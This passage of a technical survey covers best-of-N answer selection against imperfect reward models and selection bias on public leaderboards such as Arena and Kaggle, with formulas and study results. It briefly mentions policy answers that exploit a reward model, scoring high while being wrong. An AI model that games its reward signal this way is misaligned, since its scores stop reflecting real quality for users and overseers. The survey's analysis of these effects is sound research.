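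The advantage over a well-chosen N may be small when answers are simply right or wrong. Best-of-N also matches the limit, apart from a logarithmic factor, if C is close to the largest factor by which the target raises any answer's probability. A target that gives only right answers, in their original proportions, raises all their probabilities by the same factor, so C equals the largest factor. In that case, the main benefit is that developers can increase N without searching for the point where a larger N starts to do harm.

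In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) challenge how the earlier paper, which Block co-wrote, evaluated methods. Reward models learn from pairwise comparisons, so Sriraman and Block judge a method by how often its chosen answer wins such a comparison, not by the answer's average true reward. By that measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal and earlier alternatives are not. Too large an N still does harm, but they give a variant that provably prevents this while keeping the optimal guarantee.

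### Methods that need no labels

Labels are often unavailable, but we cannot tell from the scores alone whether a reward model is reliable on the answers it scores highest. Two reward models can have the same distribution of scores even if one gives its highest scores to right answers and the other to wrong ones. Any rule that uses only the scores must treat these models alike, so it needs a further assumption to tell which one is reliable.

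Yano and colleagues assume that right answers score higher on average. Their rule fits two normal distributions to the unlabelled scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of the right answers. If the other distribution has the larger spread, the rule stops before n\*. The rule would probably mistake wrong programs for right ones if it were used with the models in Gui's test that ranked most pairs of programs in the wrong order.

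In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) adjust the method to each prompt according to how its scores are distributed near the top. They scale scores from 0 to 1 and assume that the chance of a score within g of the maximum is about g^(1/κ). If κ is 2, one answer in ten scores above 0.99. If κ is 0.5, one in 10,000 does. They call the first case heavy-tailed, meaning that many answers score close to the maximum, so the very highest scores hardly stand out. This differs from the usual sense of the term, the one used for rating errors, in which a bounded score cannot have a heavy tail.

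Their method estimates κ from the top √N scores. Each candidate then gets the weight

[1 + (α − 1)U/λ]^(1/(α − 1)), with α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where λ sets how strongly the score counts and κ₀ is typically the median κ across prompts. The method draws one of the N candidates with probability proportional to these weights. When κ is small, α is close to 1 and the weight is nearly exponential in the score, as under a KL penalty. When κ is large, α approaches 2 and the weight becomes linear, as under a χ² penalty. The reasoning is that if many answers crowd near the maximum, a greedy choice gains little extra score for the risk it takes, while a rare high score may be worth pursuing.

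Hsu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, with N up to 1,024. As N grew, the true reward from Best-of-N often rose and then fell, while InferenceTimePessimism stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails generally reached a higher true reward than InferenceTimePessimism and did not decline. Their formula for the χ² rule leaves out the constant that Huang and colleagues subtract from each score. Without it, an answer scoring 1 is at most twice as likely to be selected as an equally common one scoring 0.5, however weak the penalty. If the experiments used that formula, it may partly explain why InferenceTimePessimism stopped improving early. Hsu and colleagues also warn that their estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than about 50 answers and can be wrong when the distribution of scores has several peaks.

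Gui's AUC of 0.355 for the spread of scores is a reason to doubt that score tails reveal where a reward model fails. It does not test Best-of-Tails, which uses a different statistic and adjusts to each prompt. Gui and colleagues did not compare the two directly because the public data lacked scores on a scale with a known maximum. The results are compatible if Best-of-Tails works by weakening the preference for high scores where a strong preference gains little, without detecting errors. That would not help with a reward model like Starling on Python programs, where even a mild preference for high scores lowers correctness.

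Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalize unfamiliar answers because they assume that a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike its usual inputs. Their method, called caution, trains a small network on the policy's ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal features. The network predicts less accurately on unusual answers, so its squared error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. The method subtracts a multiple of this error from each answer's score and picks the answer with the highest result. Computing the penalty takes about as much compute as computing the score.

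They sampled up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B and trained the predictor only on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K). The table gives accuracy at N = 512, with the highest accuracy at any N in brackets.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% (79.3%) | 8.5% (11.5%) | 1.7% (17.3%) |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% (82.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |
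| Penalty alone | 80.3% (81.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

On GSM8K, the combination beat the reward model alone even at the reward model's best N, which capping N could not have achieved. On the two harder tasks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked better. Part of the gain may come from formatting. In Yu and colleagues' example, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was wrong and lacked the required final line, and the penalty moved it to 996th place.

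Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's features more accurately but led to slightly worse choices, apparently because they also predicted the features of unusual answers well. Predicting a random network's features worked much worse, reaching a final accuracy of at most 74.9% on GSM8K, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's own features in the same experiment.

Yu and colleagues prove that, under fairly strong conditions, caution beats best-of-N in a simplified model where true reward is a linear function of an answer's features. The weakness of caution is that excellent answers can be unusual too. When most of the policy's answers to a problem make the same mistake, the rare correct one may look as unfamiliar as an answer that exploits the reward model.

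## A public leaderboard where entrants choose which scores to publish

A company can use best-of-N on whole models, as well as on single answers, by testing several versions of a model on a public leaderboard and publishing only the highest score. Even if each score is unbiased given the truth, the optimizer's curse makes the published one too high on average. This is a simple case of adversarial failure, since the company wants a high rank and readers want to know which model is best.

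The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and publishes a rating for each model. Small errors in these ratings can move a model many places. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the top model won only 58% of its battles against the model ranked 20th, a lead of about 56 points.

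### Private testing before Llama 4

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of about 2 million Arena battles, found that companies could test unreleased models under false names without having to publish the results. Meta tested 27 variants in March 2025, just before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that read images. Google tested 10 between January and March. Singh and colleagues concluded that only a few companies knew about this option. Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test as many variants as Arena had room for.

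If all 27 of Meta's variants were equally good, the highest-scoring one would be rated about 22 points too high on average after 1,000 votes per variant, and about 13 points too high after 3,000. When a model wins about half of its battles against opponents with well-established ratings, n votes give its rating a standard error of about 347/√n points, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. The largest of 27 independent normal errors averages 2.0 standard errors. Halving the inflation takes four times as many votes. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) gives the same rule for benchmarks with a fixed list of tasks.

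Singh and colleagues also tried this on Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes only the higher rating still benefits from the noise. The intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points for each copy, so publishing the higher of the two ratings raises the published score by about 6 points on average.

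The two sides disagreed more about a simulation. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena replied that the spread of scores in the simulation was arbitrary, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives 14 points for that case, so Arena's figure is plausible.

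To gain 50 points by publishing the best of 20 variants, a company would need variants whose ratings have a standard deviation of about 27 points. With 3,000 votes per variant, voting noise has a standard deviation of only 6.3 points. The rest of the spread would have to come from real differences in how much voters like the variants, and by the shrinkage formula about 47 of the 50 points would be real. Arena made a similar argument, that any large gain must come from a better model and that helping companies find their best model is good. This is true only if "better" means more popular with Arena's voters.

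On a benchmark with fixed questions, related variants tend to make the same mistakes, so testing many of them inflates the best score less than testing the same number of independent variants. Yang and Chen (2026) calculated in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that 27 related variants call for the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. They also checked 394 pairs of adjacently ranked models on another leaderboard, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be statistically significant even without hidden testing.

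### Fresh votes and Arena's new rules

Retesting the winner on fresh votes removes the inflation, just as a second, independent estimate does for a chosen investment project, but only if Arena leaves the old votes out of the rating. If it adds 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 old ones, 13 points of inflation fall only to about 8.

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a company can test at once, perhaps to three. They also asked it to retire open and proprietary models at equal rates, return to a sampling method that favours models with uncertain ratings, and list every model it retires.

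Arena chose a milder remedy. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since 18 September 2025 Arena has marked a privately tested model's rating as "preliminary" until the model has collected enough fresh votes after release. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several variants and see the results privately. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. A company that wants a rating before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release.

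Publishing all 27 scores would help even without fresh votes. If the ratings varied no more than sampling error in the votes would produce, readers could infer that the variants were about equally good and shrink the highest rating to the average.

However, it would not stop companies from publicly entering near-copies of a model. Each copy collects its own votes, which gives the company another chance at a lucky score. In simulations by Hays and colleagues based on Arena's data, one extra copy moved some models up by seven places or more. They propose that each company rank its own entries in advance, and that no entry receive a higher score than one its company ranked above it. If a company enters two identical copies, its highest corrected score is then always the original score of the copy it ranked first, so the second copy gives no advantage. But a company may not know which of its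 models is best, and a wrong ranking can lower a good model's score.

### A general limit on selection bias

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove a limit on selection bias that applies to any way of choosing which result to report. Let Xᵢ be the error in the score of entry i, and T the entry that someone chooses. Each error averages zero and is sub-Gaussian with scale s. Then

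|E[X_T]| ≤ s√(2I),

where I is the mutual information between the errors and the choice. It measures, in nats, how much knowing the choice reveals about the errors.

The proof uses the earlier bound on how far a KL divergence can raise an average error. Let pᵢ be the probability of choosing entry i, and Dᵢ the KL divergence of the errors' distribution when i is chosen from their usual distribution. When i is chosen, its error averages at most s√(2Dᵢ). Averaging over all entries gives

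E[X_T] ≤ Σ pᵢ · s√(2Dᵢ) ≤ s√(2 Σ pᵢDᵢ) = s√(2I).

The second step holds because the square root is concave, and the last step holds because Σ pᵢDᵢ is the mutual information. Applying the same argument to −X gives the lower limit.

A choice among k entries can carry at most log k nats of information, so the bias is at most

s√(2 log k).

This is 2.57s for 27 entries and 5.26s for a million, compared with actual values of 2.0s and 4.86s for independent normal errors. Testing more fixed entries therefore increases the bias very slowly, provided the errors are sub-Gaussian.

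The bias can be much smaller if the choice depends little on the errors. If one variant is so much better that it wins 90% of the time, and the other 26 split the remaining wins equally, I is at most 0.65 nats and the limit falls to 1.14s. This matches the optimizer's curse, which disappears when the company is certain to pick the best project. If the company chooses before seeing the scores, or uses separate data to choose, I is zero and there is no bias.

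### Entrants who learn from their scores

The limit of √(2 log k) applies when the k entries are fixed in advance. An entrant who uses earlier scores to design the next entry can far exceed it. Blum and Hardt studied this on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, where entrants submit predicted labels for a set of test examples. Kaggle calculates public scores from some of the hidden labels during the contest and uses the rest for the final ranking.

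Suppose the public score uses 4,000 hidden labels, and every label is a coin flip. No method can be more than 50% accurate on new examples, and the score of a random submission has a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The best of 1,000 random submissions scores about 52.6%.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that makes better use of the same 1,000 submissions. The attacker keeps the roughly 500 that score at least 50%, then takes a majority vote among them for each label. Each of these submissions matches the hidden labels slightly more than half the time, and the vote combines their small advantages. The final submission scores about 61% but is only 50% accurate on new examples. With k submissions and n labels, the bias grows in proportion to √(k/n). Russo and Zou's limit still holds, but the final submission now depends on 1,000 yes-or-no answers, which can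 carry up to 693 nats, compared with at most 6.9 for a choice among 1,000 fixed entries.

This example also shows why the average error is a poor guide to a score's accuracy once someone searches for the largest error. Over all possible submissions, the errors average zero and are typically less than one percentage point. Yet one submission matches every hidden label and scores 100%, an error of 50 points. A random search would never find it, but an entrant who sees exact scores could find it in about 4,000 submissions by changing one label at a time and checking whether the score rises. A guarantee against such an entrant has to cover the largest error the entrant can find, as the 2ε bound does.

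Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, gives entrants less information. It works as follows:

1. Score each new submission privately.
2. If it beats the entrant's best published score by more than a margin η, publish the new score, rounded to a multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

An accuracy between 0 and 1 can improve by η at most about 1/η times. The entrant learns only when these improvements happened and the new scores, which is roughly (1/η) · log(k/η) nats of information. By Russo and Zou's limit, the resulting bias is at most on the order of √(log(k/η)/(ηn)), while the margin adds an error of up to about η. A smaller margin gives more precise scores but leaks more information. The two errors balance when η is about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which is also the order of the total error bound that Blum and Hardt prove. No leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order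 of √(log k/n).

They also give a version that sets the margin automatically, at about one standard error of the difference between two submissions. This version showed only a small bias under their attack. An entrant with many accounts can weaken the protection, because each account receives its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of labels the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

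Real contests have shown much less overfitting than the attack might suggest. Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle contest on photo quality with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams. The leading entries did slightly worse on the public labels than on the private ones, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and final scores in more than a hundred Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

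One possible reason, which Blum and Hardt suggest, is that entrants often use the public score only to check whether a new submission clearly beats their last one, which amounts to applying the Ladder themselves. Kaggle also helps by limiting how often people can submit and by basing the final ranking on labels for which they have received no scores. The contests are therefore good evidence that ordinary reuse of a test set does little harm, but weaker evidence about a leaderboard where entrants compete for the public score itself.

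### Shaping the model to suit the voters

Collecting new votes corrects a score that was high by luck, but it does not help if a company changes its model to suit the voters. Meta entered a special version of Llama 4 on Arena. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Arena wrote that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the publicly released version as a separate entry.

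Suppose the 27 variants are equally useful but differ in how much their style appeals to voters, with a standard deviation of 20 points. After 3,000 votes each, the best rating will be about 42 points above the average. Retesting that variant on fresh votes removes only about 4 of these points. The other 38 come from its style, which will appeal to new voters just as much. In the terms used for the pumpkin scale, the style's appeal is a fixed error, and private testing helps a company find a variant with a large one.

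A company can also learn from votes what appeals to voters. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of prompts chosen to resemble Arena's. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result does not measure the gain on Arena itself. It is still evidence that a model can get much better at one kind of evaluation without improving much elsewhere.

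Arena can correct for a fixed error once it knows the cause. In May 2026 it found that voters in one type of battle favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. It added terms for both effects to the Bradley–Terry model. A similar correction for style would be harder, because a clear and friendly answer may really be more useful.

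When language models are the judges, the choice of judge adds another fixed error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that confidence intervals that ignore this error become less reliable as the number of test items grows, because the intervals narrow but the judge's preferences remain. In an analysis of Arena data, a judging procedure designed to average out these preferences reduced the possible gain from gaming by roughly 43%.

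A model's rank also depends on which opponents it faces. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that adding ten copies of the opponent that most favoured a model usually raised that model by one to seven places, and in one case by 15. A single rating cannot fully describe a model that does unusually well against particular opponents, so more votes from the same battles would probably not remove this advantage.

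### Tests that entrants know in advance

A developer can specialize in the same way if it knows what a benchmark will test, even if it never sees the questions. Suppose a benchmark covers mathematics and programming but not medical advice. A developer with a limited training budget will score highest by neglecting medical advice. Even if the scores are perfectly accurate for the skills the benchmark covers, training to raise them can produce a worse model for the public.

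Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 conference paper, model this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter. If it announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer trains for those, and the evaluator cannot guarantee the model that would be best for society. If it instead draws a task at random from a private set, the developer does best by training for every task it thinks might appear, in proportion to how likely each one seems. The loss to society is then at most

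4B · TV,

where B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any task. TV is the total variation distance between the developer's beliefs about the test and the tasks' real importance, which is zero if the two match and at most 1.

Secrecy helps because the developer may know about important tasks that the evaluator does not, and may train for them in case they are on the test. Despite the secrecy, a developer who correctly guesses that the evaluator can test only mathematics and programming will neglect medical advice. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on developers' beliefs, which are hard to measure.

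Repeated testing also reveals what the evaluator knows. If the evaluator uses k tasks in each round and there are F tasks in all, the paper's bound on the loss after t rounds is

4B · kt/(kt + F),

assuming that the developer's initial beliefs match the tasks' real importance. With 400 tasks and four per round, the bound is 0.36B after ten rounds. After 34 rounds it exceeds B, the most that any choice of model could lose, so it no longer guarantees anything. Using fewer tasks per round slows the leak but makes each score noisier.

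The remedy is to keep adding kinds of tasks that the test has missed, for example by following up users' complaints. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 tasks based on a standard benchmark, where the evaluator initially knew only tasks that used four of eight skills. The loss grew as the developer learned what the evaluator tested, but when the evaluator made corrections, the loss eventually fell, and faster corrections made it fall further. Adding new questions of the same kind would not have reduced the loss in this way. Arena receives new prompts every day, but if its voters' tastes stay the same, companies can keep learning to please them.
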